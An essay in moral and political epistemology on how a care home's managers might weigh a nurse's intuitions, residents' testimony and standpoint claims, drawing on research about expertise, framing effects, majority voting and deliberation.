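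Clarke's main reply is that Huck does badly when he stops reflecting. After the slave hunters leave, Huck resolves not to bother about right and wrong and to do "whichever come handiest at the time". Later, slave hunters capture Jim, and Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's plan for an elaborate escape, though they could easily have freed Jim at once. For three weeks Jim lives with rats that bite him. He damages his teeth on a piece of brass candlestick the boys hid in his food, and Huck remarks on how well the trick worked. Even on the raft, when Jim planned to rescue his children, Huck felt sorry for the man who owned them. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to overcome wrongful moral assumptions. *Huck Finn, Aristotle, and Anti-Intellectualism in Moral Psychology* (2012) also rejects Arpaly's verdict, because Huck may be blameless for not believing that he should help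 Jim without being praiseworthy for helping him.

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, puts little weight on the escape chapters because Twain seems to have given up on careful psychology by then. He instead disagrees with Arpaly because he thinks Huck already half recognises that his motive is moral, and he finds support in Twain's own life. At ten, Twain saw a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore. He believed the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed "somehow wrong, though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain".

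This disagreement affects how a designer would find such knowledge. If Holton is right, an interviewer could ask Huck whether anything about turning Jim in feels wrong, and record the answer without requiring a reason. If Arpaly is right, Huck would sincerely report that he was weak, and only someone watching what he did could detect his moral knowledge. Either way, the escape chapters are a reason not to treat his feelings as decisive.

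### Intuition as learning

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, suggests how a boy could learn that someone is a person without thinking about it. He draws on neuroscience to argue that the emotional system is a flexible learning system, whereas some psychologists had traced moral intuitions to fast, automatic emotional reactions triggered by a situation. On Railton's view, a long journey with Jim could have changed what Huck felt about him, much as thirty years of working nights could have changed what the nurse feels when a man gets out of bed.

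Greene (2017), one of the researchers whom Railton had criticised, replied that some intuitions, including ones that people experience as the voice of duty or virtue, may only reflect the limits of emotional learning. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that the learning is sophisticated but argues that philosophers must still give reasons to trust its results. That demand is fair, because someone who learns well in a slaveholding town will pick up many of the town's values. Railton's account makes it reasonable to take the nurse's intuitions seriously, but how far to trust them depends on what she has been able to learn on her corridor.

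### Are trained reasoners any steadier?

The ethicist's judgment needs the same scrutiny. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read two cases swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed two other groups. If explicit reasoning corrects intuition, the philosophers' years of training in it should have made them harder to sway with something irrelevant. The order even affected which general principles they accepted afterwards. The share who endorsed the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, was 62 per cent after one order and 46 per cent after the other.

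A second study tested reasoning under more favorable conditions. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Everyone rated Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. Half also rated Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, and the other half rated Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

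The table gives the share of people who rated both of their cases as equally bad.

| Group and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, both pairs | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, both pairs | 42% | 52% |

People judged the switch more harshly when they had just condemned pushing or dropping someone, and its average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.2. The size of the order effects did not differ reliably between philosophers and other academics. The larger shift among ethics specialists may be due to chance. Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce the order effects.

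Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a safe programme and a gamble in a disaster that would otherwise kill hundreds. When the options were worded in terms of deaths, 79 per cent of the philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when equivalent options were worded in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. One earlier finding did not replicate, as the order of the cases no longer affected whether philosophers endorsed double effect.

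Horvath and Wiegmann later ran a preregistered experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, that tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing swayed both groups, with no significant difference between them. The philosophers did better in one case, about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed less when the question mentioned the fisherman's death instead of the swimmers' rescue, while philosophers showed no significant change. That result would no longer be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

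These studies weaken the case for letting the ethicist overrule the nurse, because an ethicist who happened to think of the wrong example first could build a principle on it and defend that principle very well. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends ethicists' use of thought experiments against sceptics who rely on such studies. A minute or two with an invented case is a poor sample of how ethicists work, and someone who spends months on a problem will probably consider the cases in more than one order. The experiments also measure whether judgments are stable, not whether they are right, and they don't show how nurses would have done.

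### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions work. They set out to debate the matter and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which the things a person can notice are reliably linked to what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those links. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is skilled, because an unskilled guess can feel just like a skilled one.

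Nurses in newborn intensive care met both conditions. They could spot life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Long-term political forecasters do not meet these conditions, and they do no better than people who read the newspapers. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists court judges, whose work perhaps comes closest to moral judgment, among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly. Nurses are listed among both the good and the poor performers, because they are expert at some of their tasks and not at others.

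The night nurse also meets both conditions for some of her judgments but not others. She meets them when she judges whether walking with a restless man will calm him, because she has done this thousands of times and learns within minutes whether it worked. It is harder for her to learn whether he would come to harm alone in the garden, since accidents are rare and she could take bad risks for years before one happened. She can't learn from what happens afterwards whether she should stop a man who would be safer indoors but badly wants to go out. If he goes back to bed, it may be because he feels reassured or because he has given up.

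The nurse might get some moral feedback from other people. Setman, in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, argues that blame is one of the main ways people become attuned to reasons over time, and a resident's angry daughter could certainly teach her something. But the residents who suffer most from a bad decision may have forgotten it by morning, so the nurse hears least from them. Blame can also teach the wrong lesson, as it did with Huck Finn.

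Feedback can also mislead when people's actions make their own predictions come true. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Similarly, a nurse who is convinced that a resident is aggressive may handle him roughly until he hits her. All this gives the managers reason to trust her about who is frightened and who will settle, but not to treat her as an authority on whether the building should be locked.

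### Drawing on skill without asking for arguments

The managers could start by asking for verdicts on concrete cases. They take twenty nights from the home's log, remove the endings, and ask the nurse and several colleagues which residents they would have let out, without requiring reasons. They repeat some cases weeks later, with the names and order changed, to catch anyone guessing. Kahneman and Klein report that experienced judges often reach different conclusions from the same information. In one study of 29 clinicians, a statistical model of each clinician's own judgments nearly always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinician did.

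A nurse who turned every resident back would pass the repetition test perfectly, so the managers would have to include nights when a resident went out and came to no harm, and see whether she ever recognises one. They could also add a resident unlike any she has nursed, as Annas's argument suggests. A good nurse might do badly on written cases that leave out how the resident was walking, so film would be fairer to her.

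**Records of conduct** avoid that problem. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that the only way to tell whether someone is courageous is to see how he responds spontaneously in many different situations. The managers could compare the nurse's nights with other nights for the same residents, looking at falls, sedatives and how long people stay distressed. A bad nurse's corridor might be quiet because she gives residents twice as many sedatives, and the comparison could reveal this. Since she writes the log herself, the managers would also need the pharmacy's figures. They would have to choose what to count, too, and counting falls but not hours outdoors would favour a nurse who keeps everyone in.

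We can also look at how ethicists behave. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* reports that classic ethics books were more likely to be missing from libraries than comparable books on other subjects. This is weak evidence about ethicists, because students borrow those books too, but it doesn't support the idea that people who reason well about morality behave better.

The nurse's colleagues have seen more of her work than anyone else, so the managers could ask them for **nominations**. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts this way. Firefighters might say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Kahneman and Klein want agreement among colleagues, and also evidence that the agreement reflects real success. The day shift may admire a nurse because the residents are all still asleep when the shift starts. To check,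 the managers can ask each colleague privately to describe a particular night when her presence made a difference. They can also ask people who don't benefit from a quiet corridor, such as relatives and residents who are able to answer. If the day staff praise her but the residents shrink from her, the staff probably admire her for the wrong reasons.

Finally, they can ask **what she attends to**. In *Attunement and Reason*, Wu explains sensitivity to moral reasons as a readiness to attend to them. People can often say what they noticed even when they cannot say why it mattered. Researchers learned what the newborn-care nurses knew by asking them about specific incidents. This drew out a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings at another hospital and used them to train new nurses. A values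 card, a short written record of what someone attends to when choosing, puts such answers in a standard form.

A careless nurse may reveal her carelessness by talking mostly about the clock and the paperwork. But a careless nurse who is articulate will avoid mentioning them, and an honest expert may be mistaken about what guided her, so the managers should check the answers against other nights. Suppose the night nurse says that the man she let out had put his coat on, while the man she turned back kept touching the wall. Other staff can watch for both signs. If residents in coats settle no better outdoors than residents without them, either she can tell who will settle but has misdescribed how, or she can't tell. Her record with the same residents would help to show which is true.

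## Deciding whose view counts as a group's standpoint

The managers can test the nurse against her own record, but the resident raises a different problem. He tells them that people hate living behind locked doors. They have good reason to believe him about his own two years, but his claim is about people in general, and a woman who once lived in another locked home might tell them that she slept better there. If the procedure is to credit what such people know as a group, the managers need a way to establish the group's view.

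Standpoint theorists have argued for fifty years about whose view counts as a group's standpoint. Their tradition goes back to Marx's idea that workers are better placed than owners to see how exploitation works. From the 1970s, feminist philosophers and sociologists extended this idea to women's lives, and later to other kinds of disadvantage. A designer who borrows from them could decide whose view counts by people's place in society, by an understanding they have worked for, by a majority vote, or by selecting those who know most about disadvantage. Someone has to judge under each of these rules, but who that is can vary.

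### Three theses

*Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich, 2025) describes standpoint theory as combining three claims. The *situated-knowledge thesis* is that a person's place in the social structure shapes what she can easily find out, what she tends to notice and which concepts she has for it. The *achievement thesis* is that people must achieve a standpoint through political or intellectual struggle against their society's dominant ideas, because their social location alone does not give them one. The *epistemic-privilege thesis* is that people who have achieved a standpoint understand some matters better than people who have not. Most theorists limit this privilege to particular subjects, so a standpoint on care homes would not make someone an authority on tax.

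A social location need not match a category such as race or sex. Milanovich's examples include people who work overnight. Sleeping by day feels much the same in Seattle as in Kansas City, and few coffee shops in either city are open at midnight, so night workers learn similar things even if they have different employers. The night nurse is in this location, and residents of locked homes are in another, whatever their race, sex or former occupation.

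Milanovich borrows a case from the philosopher Briana Toole to separate the first thesis from the second. Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair, has classes on the upper floors of a college building in Manhattan. She has to wait for lifts, and for someone to open any door without an automatic button. In the college's accessibility survey, she lists specific improvements, while her fellow student Janie answers that things seem fine. Milanovich thinks that Elsabeth has an *epistemic advantage*, which comes from her location, but not yet the *epistemic privilege* of a standpoint. She knows where the barriers are but has not worked out how she learned this from her position or why others rarely notice them.

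That kind of advantage is all the managers need for many practical questions, such as how long residents wait for a key, but it has limits. Milanovich points out that Elsabeth is unlikely to ask the college to knock the building down and start again, because she knows what construction costs and how hard it is to get even small changes. Residents who have spent years asking staff for a key may likewise ask to get it faster and never suggest leaving the door unlocked.

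### Going by social location alone

The simplest rule is to treat the view of someone in the relevant social position as the group's view. This has some basis, since Tilton (2024) observes in *That's Above My Paygrade* that anyone who wants to know whether a philosophy department is sexist will probably get a more accurate answer from a woman who works there. But she also explains that standpoint theorists reject the *automatic privilege thesis*, on which marginalized people know better simply because of their social position. The thesis doesn't explain how that position produces knowledge, and some marginalized people sincerely accept the ideas used to justify their treatment.

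Members of a group also disagree. Milanovich treats a shared location as a simplified model that can be informative without representing every member. Two residents who have lived behind the same door for the same two years may reach opposite conclusions about it, and their shared location doesn't determine which conclusion counts as the group's.

In practice, the managers would hear from whoever came to the meeting. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a conversation with Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind, so he too lacked the experience she was trying to respect.

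Táíwò thinks such mismatches are common, because schooling, wealth and immigration law filter who reaches influential settings. The people who get through tend to differ from the rest of their group in the respects that matter. His parents entered the United States under rules that favoured skilled workers, which helps explain his education. He writes that if he had grown up where Helen imagined, the two of them would probably not have been on the phone. Routinely deferring to such spokespeople encourages what he calls *elite capture*, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources.

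Selection also affects which resident the managers hear. He can talk to them about a locked home because he left it, remembers it and can sit through a meeting. Someone with severe dementia who still lives there can do none of these things. If the managers go by location, they judge what the group thinks when they define the group and choose whom to invite, even if they believe they are only listening.

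### Winning a standpoint

If a standpoint has to be achieved, a spokesperson needs more than the right social position. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, explains what achieving one involves by comparing it with expertise. She begins with two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If both have read the bill and are equally good at sums, neither is more likely to be right. If one has drunk too much, or guessed without looking at the bill, the other is more likely to be right. For Toole, people have an epistemic advantage when they have more of the relevant evidence or are better at using it. Oppressed people often have more evidence about their oppression because it happens to them.

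A standpoint takes training as well. In *consciousness-raising*, people compare their experiences, much as Vanello describes victims of harassment doing, and ask how their position in society produces the patterns they find. Toole likens this to medical training. A patient who reads a file recording anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face may think of panic attacks, while a doctor reading the same file infers high blood pressure. People who have the concept of colorism, a prejudice in favour of lighter skin, can notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones, a pattern that people without the concept may miss. Toole concludes that consciousness-raising is necessary and sufficient for the privilege of a standpoint, and that being marginalized is neither.

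Tilton agrees that outsiders can achieve a standpoint, and argues that standpoint theorists have to accept this, though some have denied it. Sharon Crasnow held that only marginalized people can have the privilege, and Patricia Hill Collins wrote that the angle of vision Black women share is "unavailable to others". Many theorists also believe that a standpoint gives people important knowledge they cannot get any other way. Together, these two claims imply that members of dominant groups can never understand important facts about other people's oppression. Tilton considers this implausible, and politically harmful because it gives dominant groups an excuse for ignorance. Her example is the philosopher Kate Manne, who set out to explain how misogyny keeps all women in their place but concentrated on straight, white, cisgender women because she thought her own social position would make her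 botch anything wider.

The answer determines whether an idealized ethicist could gain the standpoint by reflection or the procedure would have to include people who already have it, as in the dispute between Dror and his critics. If Tilton is right, the ethicist could earn the standpoint. She would still lack the residents' perspective, Tilton's word for how a person's position shapes what they know, but she would not need it to understand how the home treats them.

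If outsiders can achieve a group's standpoint, somebody has to decide whether a particular outsider has done so. An ethicist who has spent months with former residents could claim to understand their situation better than a resident who disagrees with her. Toole acknowledges that standpoint theory has trouble identifying who has a standpoint, and leaves the problem to others. She offers the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists, as a clear case to start from. Their 1977 statement criticised both the white-led feminist movement and male-dominated Black nationalism.

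Toole's own comparison suggests a partial solution. A doctor can confirm high blood pressure with a cuff, and anyone can count magazine covers. When a standpoint helps people notice something that others can check, those people can show that they are right, as the newborn-care nurses did when the blood tests came back. Former residents who have compared their experiences might predict that staff at a locked home record requests to go out as "agitation", and the managers could check the records. But Toole also says that someone with a feminist standpoint may see harassment where another person sees harmless flirtation, and there is no comparable test for that. In such cases, whoever certifies that people have completed their consciousness-raising decides whose view counts.

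### Bright's majority vote

Liam Kofi Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, wants nobody to have the role of certifying a group's standpoint. In passages that Milanovich quotes, he describes the achievement thesis as demanding that an individual come to hold the perspective "appropriate to the group". Someone must have decided in advance which perspective is appropriate, and Bright suspects educated elites did. If so, achieving a standpoint means coming to "agree with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". A resident who said he liked the locked doors would be told that he had not yet achieved his own group's standpoint, and he could not use his disagreement as evidence that the elites had described the group wrongly.

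Bright instead defines the standpoint of a marginalized group as its most popular view, the one that would win a majority vote among everyone who is both affected and marginalized. He is inspired by the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who rejected "car window sociology", the kind of theory someone might form about a neighbourhood while driving through it. To find out what a group thinks, an investigator has to study what its members do and say. A leader then argues for that view as a good union representative would, even if she privately thinks the members are wrong.

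Under this rule nobody examines whether a resident has reflected enough, but whoever organises the vote still has to make several decisions. The managers would have to decide who is affected and marginalized. Former residents of locked homes surely are, and perhaps badly paid night staff are too. Residents may also answer differently about "locking people in" and "keeping people safe", so the wording matters, as it did in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disaster case. Bright is open to a supermajority or a more complicated way of counting but, as Milanovich notes, does not specify how a leader should choose among them.

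Because the vote is hypothetical, someone also has to estimate how people would vote. A survey would give a good estimate for former residents who can answer one. For people with severe dementia, the estimate would have to rest almost entirely on the judgment of the person making it.

### What the jury theorem needs

Bright also argues that the majority view of a marginalized group often deserves deference, and part of his case rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Schamberger gives the classical version in *metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*: under certain conditions, the probability that a majority reaches the correct decision approaches 1 as the number of voters rises. According to Horn, the theorem's defenders require voters to be competent (more likely to be right than wrong), sincere, unbiased and independent.

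Suppose that three people choose between two answers, and that each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The probability that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 0.166. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.408. Adding these gives a majority that is right about 57 per cent of the time. For any odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the general formula is

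P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* voters out of *n*. With 101 voters, the sum covers every outcome in which at least 51 of them are right. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Voters | Each right 55% of the time, independently | Each right 45% of the time, independently | Each right 55% of the time on average, with shared errors |
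|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 56% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 50% |

The last column describes people who tend to go wrong together. Imagine that all the voters heard the same reassuring talk from staff when they moved into a locked home. Each voter is right 75 per cent of the time on the half of the questions where the talk did no damage, and 35 per cent of the time on the half where it misled them. Each is still right 55 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of 101 is almost certain to be right about the first half and almost certain to be wrong about the second, so it does slightly worse than a single voter picked at random, and adding more people who heard the talk does not help.

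The theorem requires votes to be independent, meaning that someone who knows the correct answer learns nothing about one person's vote from seeing another's. These votes are not independent, because one wrong vote is a sign that the talk misled everyone on that question.

Better evidence does not guarantee competence either. The evidence that Dror grants oppressed people gives them an advantage over outsiders, but the theorem requires them to be right more than half the time. People who are right 45 per cent of the time have an advantage over those who are right 40 per cent of the time, but a large majority of them will still usually be wrong.

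Consciousness-raising can make a group more or less reliable. Discussion may correct a false belief that members all picked up in the same way, but it may also lead them to agree merely because they talked. A group of 101 people who always vote alike is no more reliable than one of them, so its discussions would have to raise each member's accuracy from 55 to 84 per cent to match the independent voters in the table. Bright's argument also draws on research into group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to take more extreme views after discussion.

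The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Horn notes that people who rely on it have to believe that policies are correct or incorrect regardless of what citizens want. The question of how long residents wait for a key has a correct answer. If the managers want to know what residents would like, they can count the votes without the theorem. Whether it is wrong to lock the doors is harder to classify, since that depends on whether desires make things good or only track what is good, which Enoch and Sobel dispute. The managers could therefore accept Bright's definition of the residents' standpoint and still doubt that the majority is right about the locks.

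### When a majority has absorbed the harm

Milanovich's reply to Bright concerns errors that a whole group shares. Marginalized people encounter the same misinformation, nationalist rhetoric and advertising as everyone else, and some of it is about them. Milanovich cites Amia Srinivasan's example of a woman in rural India whose partner is violent. After talking with her community, the woman believes that such violence is a normal and even natural part of relations between men and women. Her neighbours might well vote for the same view. On Bright's definition, that view would then be their standpoint, and their leader would have to argue for it.

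A vote also leaves out how people came to their beliefs, which can make those beliefs look fixed. Milanovich thinks a large part of a standpoint's purpose is to explain how those beliefs formed. Elsabeth may feel ashamed of needing help. If she only reports the shame, the college may conclude that disabled students would rather it didn't make a fuss. By talking it over with others, she could come to see the shame as something her society taught her. She might also discover that trans students need safe and accessible bathrooms as much as she does, and work with them.

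Bright can ask who decides that a majority has absorbed bad ideas. Milanovich answers that Bright has made the achievement thesis too rigid. People keep revising a standpoint as they learn more, so they don't have to accept a fixed doctrine to achieve one. A community's own standards largely determine what counts as an achievement, and an analysis that doesn't represent the members' experience has failed. Milanovich admits that exclusion is still possible, and denies that anyone has an undistorted position from which to recognise distortion.

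This is good advice for a group that is examining its own beliefs, but it does not fully answer Bright. The village's own standards for what counts as an achievement may be part of what is wrong with the village, while using outsiders' standards would let the educated elites decide again.

The requirement about experience is more useful to a designer, because it separates what happened to people from what they conclude about it. Suppose most residents of a locked home report waiting forty minutes for a key and add that this is to be expected. An analyst can dispute whether anyone should expect it, but if her account of the home doesn't fit the forty-minute wait, the residents can show that it is wrong. She still has more control than they do over the conclusion, since she writes the analysis and they check it.

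### Selecting people by what they know about disadvantage

An *epistocracy* is a system that gives people political power in proportion to their competence. Jason Brennan, a prominent recent defender, would let people vote only if they passed an exam, probably on basic economics and political science. He expects that the people who passed such an exam today would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed men. In *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power*, Keeling (2025) agrees that competent people should rule but changes what they must be competent in. A *standpoint epistocracy* gives power to people who know a great deal about disadvantage and oppression and are relatively free of racist, sexist and similar biases. Keeling accepts the achievement thesis, so belonging to a disadvantaged group is not enough to qualify. Keeling makes the proposal tentatively, with the more modest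 aim of showing that anyone who gives up democracy should prefer this system to Brennan's.

Keeling considers several ways of selecting the rulers:

- Community groups could write an exam for voters. Candidates might fake the answers to simple questions, and much of the knowledge may be hard to state, so the exam would use richly described scenarios and open questions with long answers.
- A ruling body could choose its own members, or a committee of community groups could choose them, provided that the committee had standpoint competence too.
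- Elections could continue, with candidates who had passed an exam, came from community groups or filled quotas for marginalized groups.
- An unelected "House of Epistocrats", similar to Britain's House of Lords but with more power, could veto what elected politicians decided. Its members would face periodic reassessment, in case holding power had worn away their standpoint.
- A lottery could pick citizens, who would then receive training in standpoint competence. Keeling would reserve more than a proportionate share of places for marginalized groups.

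Keeling leans towards the House. The exam would bring back the bias towards articulate people, since someone like the night nurse would do badly at long written answers about scenarios. Keeling argues that standpoint competence is easier to acquire than microeconomics, because marginalized people already have the evidence from daily life and can reflect on it with help from friends or podcasts. That may well be true, but an exam would still test how well they write about what they know.

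Most of the other methods need someone who can recognise competence. The committee can select for competence only if it is already competent, so someone must first have recognised competence in the committee. Keeling takes up Táíwò's warning and wants members from a wide range of backgrounds, not just the few Black women who are professional politicians. Recruiting through community groups would help, but these groups also leave people out. People with free evenings tend to run them, and a resident who needs staff to unlock the door will miss many meetings.

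The selectors could also easily protect their own opinions. Keeling suggests in a footnote that when some members of a marginalized group seem to vote badly, it may be because they lack the relevant standpoint. This will sometimes be true, but selectors who could always explain disagreement this way would never have to treat it as evidence that they were mistaken, which is the abuse Bright feared.

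Keeling is more persuasive about how much such people know. Olga Lenczewska agrees that this kind of competence matters in politics, but believes it helps people to recognise good outcomes and not to work out how to reach them. Keeling replies that women in academic philosophy know what makes the career hard for women, and so have some idea of how to make it easier. Similarly, the resident may know that he most hated having to ask, and that a key of his own would have solved much of the problem. He is less likely to know how often people with dementia come to harm outdoors. On questions like that, Keeling would have the House commission research.

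### Checking claims and asking twice

A group can avoid the question of who speaks for it on some claims by making those claims easy to check. Táíwò's example is Flint, Michigan, which began taking its water from the Flint River in 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. State officials insisted that it was safe, and produced a report that put lead levels within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. The city's emergency manager, who had overseen the switch, was African American, like many of the people drinking the water, so choosing a spokesman by social location alone could have led to him. The residents recruited scientists with laboratories, gave their neighbours kits for collecting samples, and showed that the official report was fraudulent. When Táíwò wrote, their campaign was forcing the state towards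 a $600 million settlement.

Nobody had to decide what Flint's standpoint was, because a laboratory could test the water and the residents agreed that they wanted the lead removed. The managers can use the same approach for waiting times and falls, but not for deciding whether to lock the doors, because former residents disagree about that and no laboratory test can settle it.

On that question, the managers could ask people twice. Suppose they find forty people who have lived in locked homes and send each a private ballot before any of them have met. Twenty-four favour locks. The forty then meet without the managers to compare their experiences, and when they vote again a month later, only fifteen favour locks. The first count is closest to Bright's majority view, since the votes are as independent as the managers can make them. The second follows the kind of shared examination that Milanovich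 recommends.

The people who changed sides can say what changed their minds, if they know. Some may have stopped blaming themselves for the locks after learning that staff had locked everyone in. The managers can check the homes' records, and if staff did lock everyone in, that is a reason to prefer the second count. If people mostly mention one impressive speaker, the first count deserves more weight. The managers should publish both counts and explain how they chose the forty, so that anyone they left out can ask for a ballot.

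Some of the people a lock would affect most cannot fill in a ballot. For a man who cannot, his daughter and the night nurse could each independently write down how they think he would have voted. If their answers differ, the managers should record his vote as unknown rather than choose the answer they prefer.

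## Taking in testimony and stories

When the forty former residents meet to compare their experiences, a few of them will probably do most of the talking. The managers' meeting has the same problem, because the ethicist can speak for ten minutes without notes while the resident manages only two sentences. In one of them he says that a locked door is degrading, and inviting him achieves little if the managers don't know what to do with that statement.

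### Who speaks and who is heeded

Supporters of *deliberative democracy* want citizens to settle public questions by exchanging reasons, but critics fear that confident, educated speakers will dominate. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, tested this at a Deliberative Poll, where people answer a survey, read briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. In May 2021, 664 young Americans discussed electoral reform, climate policy and economic inequality over two days, in software-moderated online groups of about ten. Kim analysed 9,810 of their speeches. The table compares only participants who spoke, and each comparison holds the other traits in the table constant.

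| Participants | Extra speaking time (day 1, day 2) | Extra arguments for or against a proposal (day 1, day 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with everyone else | 34%, 54% | 19%, 33% |
| White participants, compared with everyone else | 22%, 27% | 24%, 22% |
| People with at least a bachelor's degree, compared with bachelor's students | 30%, 54% | 20%, 37% |
| People with less education than bachelor's students, compared with those students | 5%, 26% | no clear difference, 20% |

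The bottom row doesn't show that the least educated participants were also much more likely to say nothing on the first day. Still, all these traits together explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in speaking time.

Talking more did not reliably change minds. Depending on how Kim defined the advantaged members, a group's average opinion moved towards those members' starting view in 48 to 58 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. Disagreeing with the most expressive members had a clear overall effect on only two of eight issues, with people moving towards those members on one and away from them on the other. Less educated participants did conform more when the topic was a wealth tax or a regional minimum income. These results are fairly reassuring about dominance, but most of the participants were students, and care home residents would be disagreeing with staff they depend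 on.

*Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (2025), a study of groups modelled on civil juries, is less reassuring. It analyses 407 randomly assigned six-person groups of Americans who had to agree unanimously on how to punish a company for wrongdoing. White members spoke for longer, stated their own preferences more often and were more likely to speak at pivotal moments, even after controlling for education and income. Groups also took up the preferences of white dissenters more than those of dissenters of colour. Adding a second person of colour did not narrow the gap in speaking. Members of colour were more likely to talk about fairness and the harm that companies had done, so the groups heard less about these than they might have.

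Gender gaps depend heavily on the set-up. Kim reviews an experiment in which women spoke more than men only when there were enough women in the group or when the group decided unanimously. In another, an identical argument carried less authority when it came from a character who appeared to be a woman. But in three years of discussions on Common Ground for Action, an online platform, men and women did not differ significantly overall in how much they took part, whether or not a woman moderated. Non-white participants and the oldest participants did contribute less.

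About one registered voter in 1,000 takes part in a city council meeting in a given year, according to *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), and those who do are more often older, white and homeowners, and less often women. In Jersey City, members of the public made up 41.4 per cent of the speakers but had only 25.2 per cent of the speaking time, according to *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026). Part of this gap reflects the councils' rules, which a designer could change.

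Giving everyone equal speaking time would not settle how listeners score what they hear. Kim describes Europolis, a Deliberative Poll on European Union policy, where researchers rated speeches on an index of deliberative quality. Working-class participants scored lower, mainly because they did not mention the global economy rather than because they failed to justify their views. The researchers treated such mentions as a sign of concern for the common good. A care-home form that awarded marks for mentioning "the sector as a whole" would penalise the resident in the same way.

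### Testimony, greeting, rhetoric and narrative

The Losheng Sanatorium in Taiwan resembles the care home more closely than any experiment does. The Japanese colonial government built it to forcibly isolate people with leprosy, and in the 1990s planners chose the site for a metro depot. Many residents wanted to stay where they were and keep receiving care. Officials invited their representatives to consultation meetings and gave them time to speak. The residents, most of them elderly, seldom expressed their wishes as ordered arguments, and those wishes had little effect on the rebuilding. It would be hard to prove that better arguments would have saved more of the buildings, since the authorities badly wanted a depot, but inviting the residents' representatives and letting them speak was clearly not enough.

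Sanders (1997) thought the trouble lay in deliberation itself, although she granted that opposing it "seems irrational". Some citizens are better than others at presenting their views as reasoned arguments, so a process that rewards such arguments can be undemocratic. She proposed *testimony* as an alternative, in which people would state their own perspective in their own words, without having to look for common ground or help solve a shared problem. The resident could describe what two years behind locked doors did to him without having to add an argument.

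*Waiving Jury Deliberation* takes up Sanders's doubts and reaches a narrower conclusion, that defendants should have the right to waive jury deliberation because nobody knows how reliable it is. The managers could borrow the idea by letting any witness give evidence without joining the discussion afterwards. They would still have to weigh the testimony against the risk of someone walking out in January when they decide about the doors.

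Iris Marion Young kept argument and added to it. According to a college course site, Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Elements of communicative democracy*, she proposed three further forms of communication "in addition to critical argument", to help people speak to each other when they share little understanding:

- *Greeting* is acknowledging the other people present as participants before anyone starts to argue. The chair welcomes the resident by name and speaks to him directly, not to his daughter.
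- *Rhetoric* includes emotional and figurative language, which fits what a speaker wants to say to a particular audience and occasion. He can say that the door made him feel like a parcel.
- *Narrative* conveys what a situation is like and what matters to the people in it. He can describe one night, from waking up to giving up on the key.

Scudder (2015) groups Young with Sanders as critics who believe that allowing only rational argument favours people who already have power. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young argues more broadly that discussion can use citizens' local loyalties and particular ties, and she objects to the common view that citizens should set these aside and look for what they have in common. A procedure that told the resident to speak "as a citizen, not as a former inmate" would exclude the experience that was the reason for asking him.

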